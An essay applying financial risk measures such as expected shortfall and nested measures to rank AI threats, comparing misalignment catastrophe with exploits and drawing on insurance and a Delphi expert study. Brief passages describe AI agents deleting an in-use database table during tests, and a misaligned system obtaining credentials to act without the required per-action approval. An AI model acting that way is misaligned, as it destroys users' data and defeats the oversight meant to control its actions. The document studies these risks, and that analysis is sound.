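Suppose two companies each face an independent loss of at least $1 billion with an index of 1. A company that keeps its own loss has a 10% chance of losing more than $10 billion. If the two split all their losses equally, each has an 11.5% chance. Splitting also raises the chance of exceeding any other level above $1 billion, so it is worse for anyone who prefers smaller losses.

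A company that shares pays half of its own loss and half of the other company's. When the tail is this heavy, half of an enormous loss is still enormous, so sharing gives each company two chances of having to pay an enormous amount.

The theorem also covers rare catastrophes, where a loss occurs only if a triggering event happens. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later work that extends the result to Pareto losses with different distributions.

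Whether an economy should rely on several AI models depends partly on how heavy the tail of losses is. When a flaw could cost at most $100 billion, splitting the work between two independent models lowered expected shortfall from $80 billion to $51.6 billion. If the damage instead had a tail index of 1 or less, and halving a model's use halved its damage, the split would make large losses of every size more likely.

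The result holds only if the expected loss is infinite. If losses have an upper limit, the expected loss is finite and splitting the work between two models doesn't change it, so the split can't make every level of loss more likely. It can still make fairly large losses more likely, but it makes losses near the limit less likely, because both models would have to fail almost as badly as possible. Someone who mainly fears extinction could therefore prefer two models, while someone who mainly fears a $1 trillion loss might prefer one.

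### Estimating and checking the tail

Expected shortfall can be hard to estimate even when it is finite. A simulation of 1,000 five-year periods has about a 37% chance of containing no misalignment catastrophe, 37% of containing one, and 26% of containing more. The estimated expected shortfall at 97.5% would be zero with no catastrophe, $400 billion with one, and $800 billion with two. Value at risk at the same level would almost certainly be zero.

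A risk estimate is *robust* if small changes in the data cause only small changes in the estimate. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) found a general conflict between robustness and subadditivity, and concluded that expected shortfall is less robust than value at risk estimated from past losses.

Others have questioned whether this counts against expected shortfall. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* notes that expected shortfall was meant to remedy value at risk's lack of sensitivity. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that the classical definition of robustness is unsuitable for risk measures, and replace it with an index that measures degrees of robustness. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization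 of Risk Measures*, studied the use of risk measures to choose the best option. In many simple problems of that kind, expected shortfall led to robust choices and value at risk did not.

For misalignment, the critics of robustness have the better case, since a value at risk of zero is stable only because it excludes the catastrophe. But an estimate that jumps between zero and $800 billion is not much use either.

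A better estimator of expected shortfall can help when there are data. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (Bartl and Eckstein, 2024) shows that the usual estimator performs poorly with heavy tails and that changing a single data point can distort it. The paper proposes an estimator that stays accurate even if someone has tampered with a small share of the data. But no estimator can recover a kind of loss that never appears in the sample. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) finds that with N observations, a Pareto model can't generally give reliable expected shortfalls for tails smaller than some constant divided by N. If that constant were 1, estimating the worst 2.5% would take 40 observations, or 200 years of data if each observation covers five years.

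Risk measures also differ in how easily forecasts of them can be checked after the event. A measure is *elicitable* if there is a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting its true value. Expected loss is elicitable because squared error is such a rule, but expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own.

No scoring rule can always make the true expected shortfall the best forecast. At the 97.5% level, a guaranteed loss of $50 billion has an expected shortfall of $50 billion, and so does a 1.25% chance of losing $100 billion. A rule that did would make $50 billion the best forecast for each. If a coin toss decides which of the two threats applies, the expected score is the average of the two expected scores, so $50 billion would still be the best forecast. But the true expected shortfall of the coin toss is $62.5 billion.

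Fissler and Ziegel (2015) solved the problem in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* by scoring expected shortfall together with value at risk. In the example, the two threats have values at risk of $50 billion and zero, so the correct joint forecasts differ and the contradiction disappears. The same approach works for mixtures of finitely many expected shortfalls if forecasters also report the right quantiles. However, *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that only joint forecasts can be compared this way.

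Scoring forecasts also requires observed outcomes. It could soon show which forecasters understand exploits, but five years without a misalignment catastrophe would barely help us tell whether a forecast of 0.1% or 1% was better.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, which all combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They recommend the same for AI, but acknowledge that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about models whose workings they don't fully understand.

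### Insurers as a test case

Insurers must either price uncertain losses or refuse to cover them, so their behaviour gives some evidence about which AI threats people can measure. Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and AI researchers, found that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI. Insurers collect no separate premium for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

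Insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, which CSIS warns could slow AI adoption. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers cover AI agents explicitly but exclude losses they can't yet handle, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

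A cap on each policy only partly protects against this. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, and each new contract raises the most it could lose.

Trout and colleagues think coverage in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so this view is probably somewhat optimistic. They don't extend it to the largest threats, which are losses of control, collapses of critical infrastructure and attacks with weapons of mass destruction. For these they suggest special arrangements such as a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government support. They warn that a catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown.

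Anthropic gave a similar warning when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company's own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

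This is weak evidence about the size of the tail. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and an incident could exceed the industry's capacity without having an infinite expected loss. Exclusions are ambiguous too. Chen and Wang describe a model in which agents facing extremely heavy-tailed losses gain nothing by sharing them, which would explain the exclusions. But insurers might also exclude losses because they have no data or fear that many customers will claim at once.

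The evidence more clearly shows that insurance prices are an incomplete guide to ranking threats. An insurer can stop paying at a policy limit and charge only for the losses below it. A government ranking threats has to count the losses above that limit too, because the public will bear them. For misalignment, those losses make up nearly all of the expected loss.

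## How the time horizon changes the ranking

Every score so far covers one five-year period, and the analyst calculates it once. A different period can change the ranking, because yearly risks don't all accumulate at the same rate. Discounting can change the ranking by making later losses count for less. New information can also change it when the analyst recalculates the scores, and under some measures the analyst can predict the change before the information arrives.

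### Yearly risk that grows

The running example fits a constant yearly risk. Exploits cost $24 billion over five years, or $4.8 billion a year on average, and a 0.02% yearly chance of a $10,000 billion loss adds up to about 0.1% over five years. If both rates stay constant, exploits have the higher expected loss over one, five or fifty years.

Value at risk depends on the length of the period, even when rates are constant. At the 99% level, misalignment's value at risk is zero for periods of up to 50 years and $10,000 billion for longer ones, because its accumulated chance passes 1% in the 51st year.

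A constant chance of catastrophe is hard to believe while AI systems keep getting more capable. Suppose instead that the yearly chance starts at 0.02% and doubles every year, while exploits still cost $4.8 billion a year:

| Year | Chance of catastrophe | Misalignment, expected loss that year | Misalignment, running total | Exploits, running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $4.8 billion |
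| 2 | 0.04% | $4 billion | $6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 3 | 0.08% | $8 billion | $14 billion | $14.4 billion |
| 4 | 0.16% | $16 billion | $30 billion | $19.2 billion |
| 5 | 0.32% | $32 billion | $62 billion | $24 billion |

Misalignment's yearly expected loss passes that of exploits in year three, and its running total passes in year four. A government with a three-year plan would therefore put exploits first, and one with a four-year plan would put misalignment first. Value at risk at 99% stays at zero through year five and jumps to $10,000 billion in year six. (The running totals ignore the possibility that the catastrophe has already happened, which makes a difference of only about $0.1 billion over five years.)

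The crossover depends on how fast misalignment risk grows relative to exploit risk. If exploit losses grew by 50% a year, misalignment losses would overtake them in year five, and the running total of misalignment losses would overtake that of exploit losses in year six. If exploit losses also doubled every year, the order would never change.

The ranking also depends on how long the growth lasts. The chance can't double every year forever, since it would exceed 100% in year 14. If better safeguards brought it back to 0.02% from year four onward, misalignment would exceed exploits only in year three, and its five-year total would be $18 billion, compared with $24 billion for exploits. Two analysts who agree on today's risk and its growth rate can still rank the threats differently if they expect the growth to stop at different times.

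### Shorter forecasts and the label "long-term"

People often call exploits a near-term threat and misalignment a long-term one. "Long-term" can describe when the harm would begin or how long it would last, and an extinction next year would be long-term only in the second sense. Forecasts published in 2026 made it hard to defend the claim that harm from misalignment would begin only in the long term.

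In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

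Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

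The same forecasters had made smaller changes to their forecasts during the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped to write. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed. By November, they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

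These are forecasts of capability, not of the yearly chance of catastrophe. But if that chance rises with capability, an earlier arrival of advanced AI brings forward the whole path of yearly chances. Starting the path in the table two years sooner gives a 0.08% chance in the first year, so misalignment ranks first immediately and its five-year total rises from $62 billion to $248 billion. This happens even if estimates of how dangerous advanced AI is stay the same.

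Someone who distrusts the forecasts can average over several paths. Suppose the yearly risk has a 50% chance of doubling as in the table and a 50% chance of staying at 0.02%. Misalignment's running total is then $19 billion after four years, just below the $19.2 billion for exploits. After five years, it is $36 billion. A 50% chance that the risk isn't growing therefore delays the crossover by only one year, so uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is a poor reason to plan as if it will arrive late.

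### Three reasons to discount

An analyst might discount later losses for three reasons, each of which calls for a different rate. Over short periods, none of them makes much difference. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the five-year totals in the table fall to about $53 billion for misalignment and $22 billion for exploits. The rate would have to exceed about 113% a year to rank exploits above misalignment.

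Discounting matters more when the threats are decades apart. Suppose the analyst compares five years of exploits starting now with the same five-year path of misalignment risk starting later. Exploits rank first once the delay is long enough:

| Reason for discounting | Illustrative yearly rate | Delay after which exploits rank first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money can earn a return | 5% | 18 years |
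| Later welfare counts for less | 1% | 94 years |
| People may not survive to suffer the loss | 0.1% | About 950 years |

The first reason applies to losses that money can repair. At a 5% return, someone who invests about $3,770 billion today will have $10,000 billion in twenty years. Economists often write the rate for money as

r = δ + ηg,

where δ is the discount on welfare itself, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. This assumes that the people who suffer the loss will be richer than people are now. After a misalignment catastrophe they might be much poorer, and a lost dollar would then hurt them more than it would hurt anyone today. No investment can compensate anyone for extinction, either. A market interest rate is therefore reasonable for exploits and hard to justify for the largest losses.

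Discounting welfare means treating the same suffering as less bad because it happens later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. Many philosophers reject this because a person's date of birth seems irrelevant to how much their death matters.

A welfare discount does remove most of the astronomical value of future lives. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years, about 100 million are born each year. At 1%, all future births together count as 10 billion lives, so extinction costs about 18 billion lives and not Bostrom's 10⁵². But at $1 million per life, a 0.1% chance of extinction still has an expected loss of $18,000 billion, far above the $24 billion for exploits. The discount answers much of the worry about fanaticism without moving exploits to the top. (If the population grew faster than the discount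 rate, the total would again have no limit.)

People who refuse to discount future welfare can still discount for the chance that civilization won't survive, because that is a probability rather than a preference. If disasters unrelated to the threat being ranked had a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, there would be about a 90% chance that anyone would be alive to suffer a loss a century from now. If an analyst's probabilities already include the chance of surviving that long, applying the discount again would count it twice.

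This adjustment lowers both threats by the same factor in any given year, so it affects only comparisons between years. Part of this factor can come from misalignment. If the yearly chance of a misalignment catastrophe kept doubling for ten years, the chance of avoiding one over that period would be about 81%. If such a catastrophe left no economy to attack, the expected loss from exploits in year eleven would fall from $4.8 billion to $3.9 billion.

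### When next year's order contradicts today's

New information should sometimes change a ranking. For example, misalignment may deserve a lower place if tests next year show that a safeguard works. A reversal in the order is much stranger if the analyst knows today that it will happen whatever the tests show.

*Time consistency* rules this out. It requires that if one threat is sure to rank above another next year, it ranks above it today. Expected shortfall can violate this, as two invented threats show. Next year will bring bad news or good news, each with a 50% chance. After bad news, threat X has an even chance of costing $10 billion or nothing, and threat Y costs $9 billion for certain. After good news, X has an even chance of costing $4 billion or nothing, and Y costs $3 billion for certain. The analyst averages the worst half of cases:

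| When the analyst ranks | X | Y | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next year, after bad news | $10 billion | $9 billion | X |
| Next year, after good news | $4 billion | $3 billion | X |
| Today | $7 billion | $9 billion | Y |

Threat Y ranks first today, but threat X is certain to rank first next year. A government that starts a programme against Y knows it will want to switch to X next year, whatever it learns in the meantime, and by then it will have paid to set up the programme against Y.

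The ranking reverses because the news changes which cases make up the worst half. Today, the worst half for Y contains only cases with bad news, so the $3 billion outcome doesn't count. After good news, $3 billion is Y's only possible outcome. For X, today's worst half contains the $10 billion and $4 billion outcomes, which average $7 billion. Expected loss avoids this reversal, ranking Y above X after bad news ($9 billion to $5 billion), after good news ($3 billion to $2 billion) and today ($6 billion to $3.5 billion).

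Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which a decision-maker who judges options by the average of their worst 10% of outcomes abandons a plan partway through. The first move has a 90% chance of winning 2 points. If they don't win, they choose between nothing and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 2. Before the first move, planning to gamble looks better, because the worst 10% of all outcomes average 0.7 points, compared with zero for playing safe. At the second choice, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes is a loss of 2 points, so the decision-maker plays safe instead.

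One remedy is to commit to the original plan and adjust the tail level, the share of worst outcomes being averaged, as events unfold. In this example the decision-maker would average the worst 10% at the start and all outcomes at the second choice, so gambling is the right choice both times. Pichler (2011) proved that expected shortfall can be broken down over time in this way if the tail level changes with new information. The rule is awkward for a public body because the decision-maker in this example stops being cautious just after something has gone wrong, and in the example with X and Y the two threats would need different tail levels after the same news.

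Under 97.5% expected shortfall, misalignment ranks above exploits, and this order isn't vulnerable to a sure reversal. The probabilities of catastrophe after each possible piece of news must average 0.1%, so at least one of them is 0.1% or higher. After that news, misalignment scores at least $400 billion, while exploits can never score above $60 billion. The inconsistency is a more serious objection for threats with similar scores.

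### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

An analyst might hope to find another measure that gives extra weight to the tail and never reverses in this way. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, showed how few there are. Their theorem concerns bounded losses in a setting where new random events can happen in every period. It applies to measures that satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance, score the absence of loss as zero, and meet three further conditions:

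- Law invariance: today's score depends only on the probabilities of the final losses.
- Time consistency: today's score for a loss equals today's score for the number that the loss will get next year.
- Relevance: a threat with any chance of causing a loss, and no chance of a gain, scores above zero.

Only the entropic measures qualify, and only if the caution parameter θ is the same at every date. The family includes expected loss, which is the limit as θ approaches zero, and the worst case, which is the limit as θ goes to infinity. These two limits are its only coherent members. Negative values of θ also qualify, but they reward risk.

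Exploits rank first under expected loss. Misalignment ranks first under the worst case, at $10,000 billion against $60 billion, and would still rank first if its probability were 1 in 10²⁰. Someone who insists on coherence, law invariance and time consistency therefore has to choose between expected loss, which gives the tail no special importance, and the worst case, which ignores probability. Expected shortfall, the square-root distortion and the mixtures of expected loss with expected shortfall all violate time consistency.

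The proof starts from a coin toss that raises or lowers a loss by a small amount. The score for this toss corresponds to some value of θ. A long series of such tosses, stopped at the right moments, can reproduce almost any distribution of losses. Time consistency lets the analyst score the series one toss at a time, and law invariance requires any other threat with the same final distribution to get the same score. How the measure scores very small risks therefore determines how it scores catastrophes.

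The original argument used an unlimited number of periods. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves that two periods are enough, so the theorem still applies when an analyst plans only a couple of years ahead.

Because of these conditions, the entropic measure's scores for independent threats can be added together, so an analyst can rank threats without knowing which unrelated dangers the government also faces. The measure still handles remote catastrophes poorly.

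More risk measures are time-consistent if translation invariance isn't required. Kupper and Schachermayer also proved that, under some continuity conditions, these measures are the ones that convert losses into badness, take the average, and convert it back into a loss. The badness function can be any continuous, strictly increasing function, including the square of the loss if losses can't fall below zero. These measures rank threats by expected badness, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so a supporter of expected badness can treat time consistency as another argument for the independence condition.

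### Nested expected shortfall

Law invariance is the other condition to question. Over several periods, two threats can have the same final probabilities even though people learn their outcomes at different times. Beiglböck and colleagues compare a loss that people know about after the first period with an equally likely loss that stays uncertain until the second. Ordinary law invariance requires the same score for both.

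Their weaker condition requires equal scores only if the probabilities and the flow of information both match, so many more measures qualify. An analyst can choose a law-invariant measure for each period and work backwards, first scoring the final losses based on the information that will be available next year, then applying today's measure to those scores. If every step uses a coherent measure, the combined measure is coherent too.

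*Nested expected shortfall* applies expected shortfall at each step. In the example with X and Y, next year's score is $10 billion or $4 billion for X, and $9 billion or $3 billion for Y. Taking the worst half of these outcomes gives a score today of $10 billion for X and $9 billion for Y, so X ranks first today as well as next year. Cheridito and Stadje (2009) proposed this measure in *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives*, along with a nested version of value at risk that is time-consistent but not coherent.

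The price is that caution accumulates. At the 97.5% level, one step can count a bad outcome as up to 40 times as likely as it is, and the next step can do so again. For the misalignment threat, the result depends on how the 0.1% chance arises:

| How the 0.1% chance arises | Expected shortfall, calculated once | Nested expected shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning, a 0.02% chance in each of five years | $400 billion | $394 billion |
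| A 2% chance of a warning sign, then a 5% chance of catastrophe | $400 billion | $8,000 billion |
| Three stages in a row, each with a 10% chance | $400 billion | $10,000 billion |

In the second row, the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening after a warning. That is more than the 2.5% tail, so the score after a warning is the full $10,000 billion. The warning itself has a 2% chance, which fills four fifths of the tail, so the score today is $8,000 billion. In the third row, the bad outcome fills the tail at every stage, so the score equals the worst case.

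A threat that gives warning thus scores about twenty times as high as one that gives none, though most people would rather have the warning. A defender of this scoring can reply that people would act on a warning, and that the analyst should include the effect in the probabilities. That is a fair point, but their action would have to cut the chance of catastrophe after a warning from 5% to about 0.125% to bring the score down to $400 billion.

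Gagne and Dayan found similarly excessive caution in a simulated problem. Applying the nested measure to the worst 10% at each step meant accepting a guaranteed loss of 4 points to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. Researchers who study AI systems that learn by trial and error call this measure *iterated* expected shortfall. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, as the tail shrinks toward zero, a system learning under this objective ends up maximizing the smallest reward it could get.

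Using a wider tail at each step limits the build-up. If each of five yearly steps averages the worst 48% of cases, any probability increases at most about 40-fold in total. But a catastrophe that comes without warning then scores only about $21 billion. Exploits always score at least their expected loss of $24 billion, so they move back to first place. An analyst who uses a nested measure has to choose the step length as well as the tail, and readers need to know both.

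### Pricing the actions of an AI agent

AI agents make the number of steps a practical problem, because one agent may take thousands of actions. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes a system that prices each action with outside consequences, such as issuing a refund or deleting a database table. It compares the action with a safe alternative, such as drafting the refund for a person to approve, and estimates how much risk the action adds. The agent may proceed only if a reserve budget can cover that amount.

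The system scores risk step by step, as nested expected shortfall does, but uses the entropic measure at each step. A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), warns that recalculating expected shortfall at every step does not by itself make decisions consistent. Nested expected shortfall over a thousand actions could come close to the worst case and block almost every action. The entropic measure avoids both problems because applying it a thousand times gives the same score as applying it once to the final losses.

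Chen tested the system with three AI models on two database tasks. With a budget of 500 units, it prevented all the damage in all 30 runs. With a budget of 6,500 units, enough to cover deleting a table, two of the models deleted an in-use table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two. The tests compared different budgets and unrestricted agents but not risk measures, so they support the budget system more than they support time consistency.

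The system also had to account for large risks being split into smaller ones. Under an early version of the rules, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, but ten $50 coupons needed none. A revised version adds up related payments before approving any of them. This approach suits mistakes and some exploits, where the agent has to ask permission for each action. It offers no protection if an agent obtains credentials and acts without asking, as a misaligned system might well do.

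## When the measures disagree, and what expert estimates show

If the probability of a misalignment catastrophe varies while every other figure in the running example stays fixed, each measure has a crossover above which misalignment ranks first:

| Measure | Misalignment ranks first above | Roughly one chance in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value at risk, 99% | 1% | 100 |
| Expected loss | 0.24% | 420 |
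| Expected shortfall, 97.5% | 0.015% | 6,700 |
| Square-root distortion | 0.001% | 94,000 |

Expected loss, expected shortfall and the square root all rank misalignment first above 0.24% and exploits first below 0.001%. Between those values, the order depends on the measure. At 0.1%, exploits lead only under expected loss. At 0.005%, exploits also lead under expected shortfall ($60 billion to $20 billion), but misalignment still leads under the square root ($71 billion to $32.6 billion).

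The top of this range is about 225 times the bottom, so it is almost as wide as the 250-fold gap between the sceptical and concerned experts in Lohn's brief. Evidence that the probability is above 0.24% or below 0.001% would make the choice among these three measures irrelevant.

A larger catastrophe widens the range of probabilities over which the measures disagree. If misalignment would cost $100,000 billion, the crossovers for expected loss and expected shortfall drop tenfold, to 0.024% and 0.0015%. The crossover for the square root drops a hundredfold, to about 0.00001%, so the range spans a factor of about 2,250.

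### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

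For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including deaths, money, privacy and damage to democracy. For deaths and money they are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
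| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10,000 billion or more |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, one of the groups behind the study. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because it would end democracy around the world, even if it killed nobody.

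Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for misalignment and 103 for security vulnerabilities in AI systems. The figures below are for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks.

The study splits the exploit threat between two categories. Attacks on AI systems come under security vulnerabilities, while attacks that use AI as a tool come under "weapons and cyberattacks", which also covers bioweapons and autonomous weapons. Misalignment has its own category, but "dangerous capabilities" also includes mass harm by misaligned systems.

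### Two orders from the same answers

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity, which is the average of the level numbers weighted by their probabilities. These are their top five:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for that chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
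| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, has the same mean severity as weapons and cyberattacks but a lower chance of catastrophe. Misalignment isn't in the top five, although its chance of catastrophe is about 17%. (Saeri and colleagues report that mitigation would lower it by 8 percentage points, to 9%.)

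Ranking by the chance of catastrophe moves misalignment above competitive dynamics, though by less than the rounding error. It also moves false information from fifth place to eighth or lower. The chance of catastrophe is about 14% for governance failure, and 17% for environmental harm according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press account of the study.

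False information has a high mean severity because experts expected it to do a lot of moderate harm. Its average severity level is 3.21 when catastrophic cases are left out, compared with 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. The equivalent figure for misalignment is at most about 3.12, because its overall mean can't exceed 3.44. Experts thought misalignment was more likely than false information to be catastrophic, but milder when it wasn't.

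The intervals overlap too much for either ranking to be firm, but the choice between them still affects what readers see. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, an online chart of the results, sorts by the chance of catastrophe unless the user switches to mean severity.

Both methods can also score the running example. Exploits cost $20 billion or $60 billion, which both fall in the gap between level 4 and level 5. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Thompson, one of the study's co-authors, extends level 4 to $100 billion, so exploits have a mean severity of exactly 4. The misalignment threat has a 99.9% chance of level 1 and a 0.1% chance of level 5, for a mean of 1.004. Misalignment would rank first by mean severity only if its chance of level 5 were above 75%.

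Ranking by the chance of catastrophe gives the opposite result. Exploits score zero because they never cost $100 billion, so misalignment ranks first at any probability above zero. The crossover is therefore at zero under this method and 75% under the other, a wider gap than between any two risk measures in the first table.

### What averaging the labels does

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* illustrates the calculation with a risk that has a 20% chance of level 1, 30% each of levels 2 and 3, 15% of level 4 (severe) and 5% of level 5 (catastrophic). Its mean severity is 2.55. The catastrophic level contributes 0.25 of that score, about a tenth, but at least three quarters of the expected loss, even if every catastrophe costs only $100 billion and every severe case costs the full $10 billion.

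The average compresses large losses because the level numbers are evenly spaced but their dollar values are not. Moving one percentage point of probability from level 1 to level 3 adds 0.02 to the score and at most $1 million to the expected loss. Moving one point from level 3 to level 5 also adds 0.02 to the score, but it adds at least about $1 billion to the expected loss.

For most of the scale, each level covers losses about a hundred times as large as the level below. Ranking by mean severity is therefore close to ranking by expected badness, where badness rises by one point each time the loss grows a hundredfold. This satisfies the independence condition, but few people would accept the attitude to risk it implies. For example, a coin toss between no harm and more than a million deaths has a mean severity of 3, the same as one certain death.

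There is no agreed price for voter suppression or lost privacy, so Saeri and colleagues had a fair reason to sort harms into labelled levels. They also acknowledge that harms at the same level may not be equally bad, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. But the lack of an agreed price doesn't justify averaging the level numbers, because the problem in the coin toss arises even when deaths are the only harm.

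The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a related criticism of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Many organisations set priorities with these grids, which combine a rating for frequency with a rating for severity. Cox showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. If the frequent risks are mostly mild and the rare ones mostly severe, as with exploits and misalignment, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random.

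The Delphi study avoids part of this problem because experts gave likelihoods as percentages instead of ratings. But ranking risks by mean severity level can still reverse their order by expected loss. For example, a risk that is equally likely to be level 3 or level 4 has a mean severity of 3.5 and an expected loss of at most about $5 billion. A risk with an 80% chance of level 3 and a 20% chance of level 5 has a lower mean severity, 3.4, but an expected loss of at least $20 billion.

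### Putting dollars on the levels

To apply the risk measures to the experts' answers, an analyst has to give each level a dollar value. One choice is a round figure near the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale: $10 million for level 3, $1 billion for level 4 and $1,000 billion for level 5. Levels 1 to 4 then add less than $1 billion to any score, so the chance of catastrophe gives almost the whole result:

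| Risk | Expected loss | Square-root distortion | Expected shortfall, 97.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | $215 billion | $464 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | $210 billion | $458 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Power centralization | $180 billion | $424 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Misalignment | About $170 billion | About $412 billion | $1,000 billion |
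| Competitive dynamics | $166 billion | $407 billion | $1,000 billion |
| False information | $128 billion | $358 billion | $1,000 billion |

Expected loss and the square root rank the 24 risks in the same order. Expected shortfall ties them all. Experts gave each risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigation, so the worst 2.5% of cases are catastrophic for every risk. Averaging over the worst 25% of cases would separate the risks, but in the same order as expected loss.

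The chance of catastrophe from security vulnerabilities in AI systems is above 5% and at most 21%, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks. Their expected loss is therefore between $50 billion and $210 billion, and their square-root score is between $224 billion and $458 billion. Security vulnerabilities rank below misalignment on both measures if their chance of catastrophe is below about 17%, and above misalignment if it is higher. The two tie on expected shortfall in either case.

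These results depend on using one value for every catastrophe. Level 5 runs from $100 billion to more than $10,000 billion, and from a million deaths to extinction. Misalignment would overtake weapons and cyberattacks on expected loss if its average catastrophe caused about 24% more loss, which is a small difference when level 5 spans at least a hundredfold range. The experts didn't divide their points within level 5, so their answers can't show which catastrophe would be larger.

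The size of the catastrophe also matters in the running example. If misalignment has a 17% chance of costing $10,000 billion, it ranks above exploits on every measure in the first table. If the catastrophe costs $100 billion instead, exploits rank first on expected loss, with $24 billion against $17 billion for misalignment. Misalignment still ranks first on expected shortfall, with $100 billion against $60 billion, and on the square-root measure, with $41 billion against $32.6 billion. The measures continue to disagree until the catastrophe costs more than about $141 billion.

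### Reasons to doubt the probabilities

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, warns against combining the figures because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, which could fall under both the dangerous capabilities and weapons categories. Adding up the expected losses would count that catastrophe twice.

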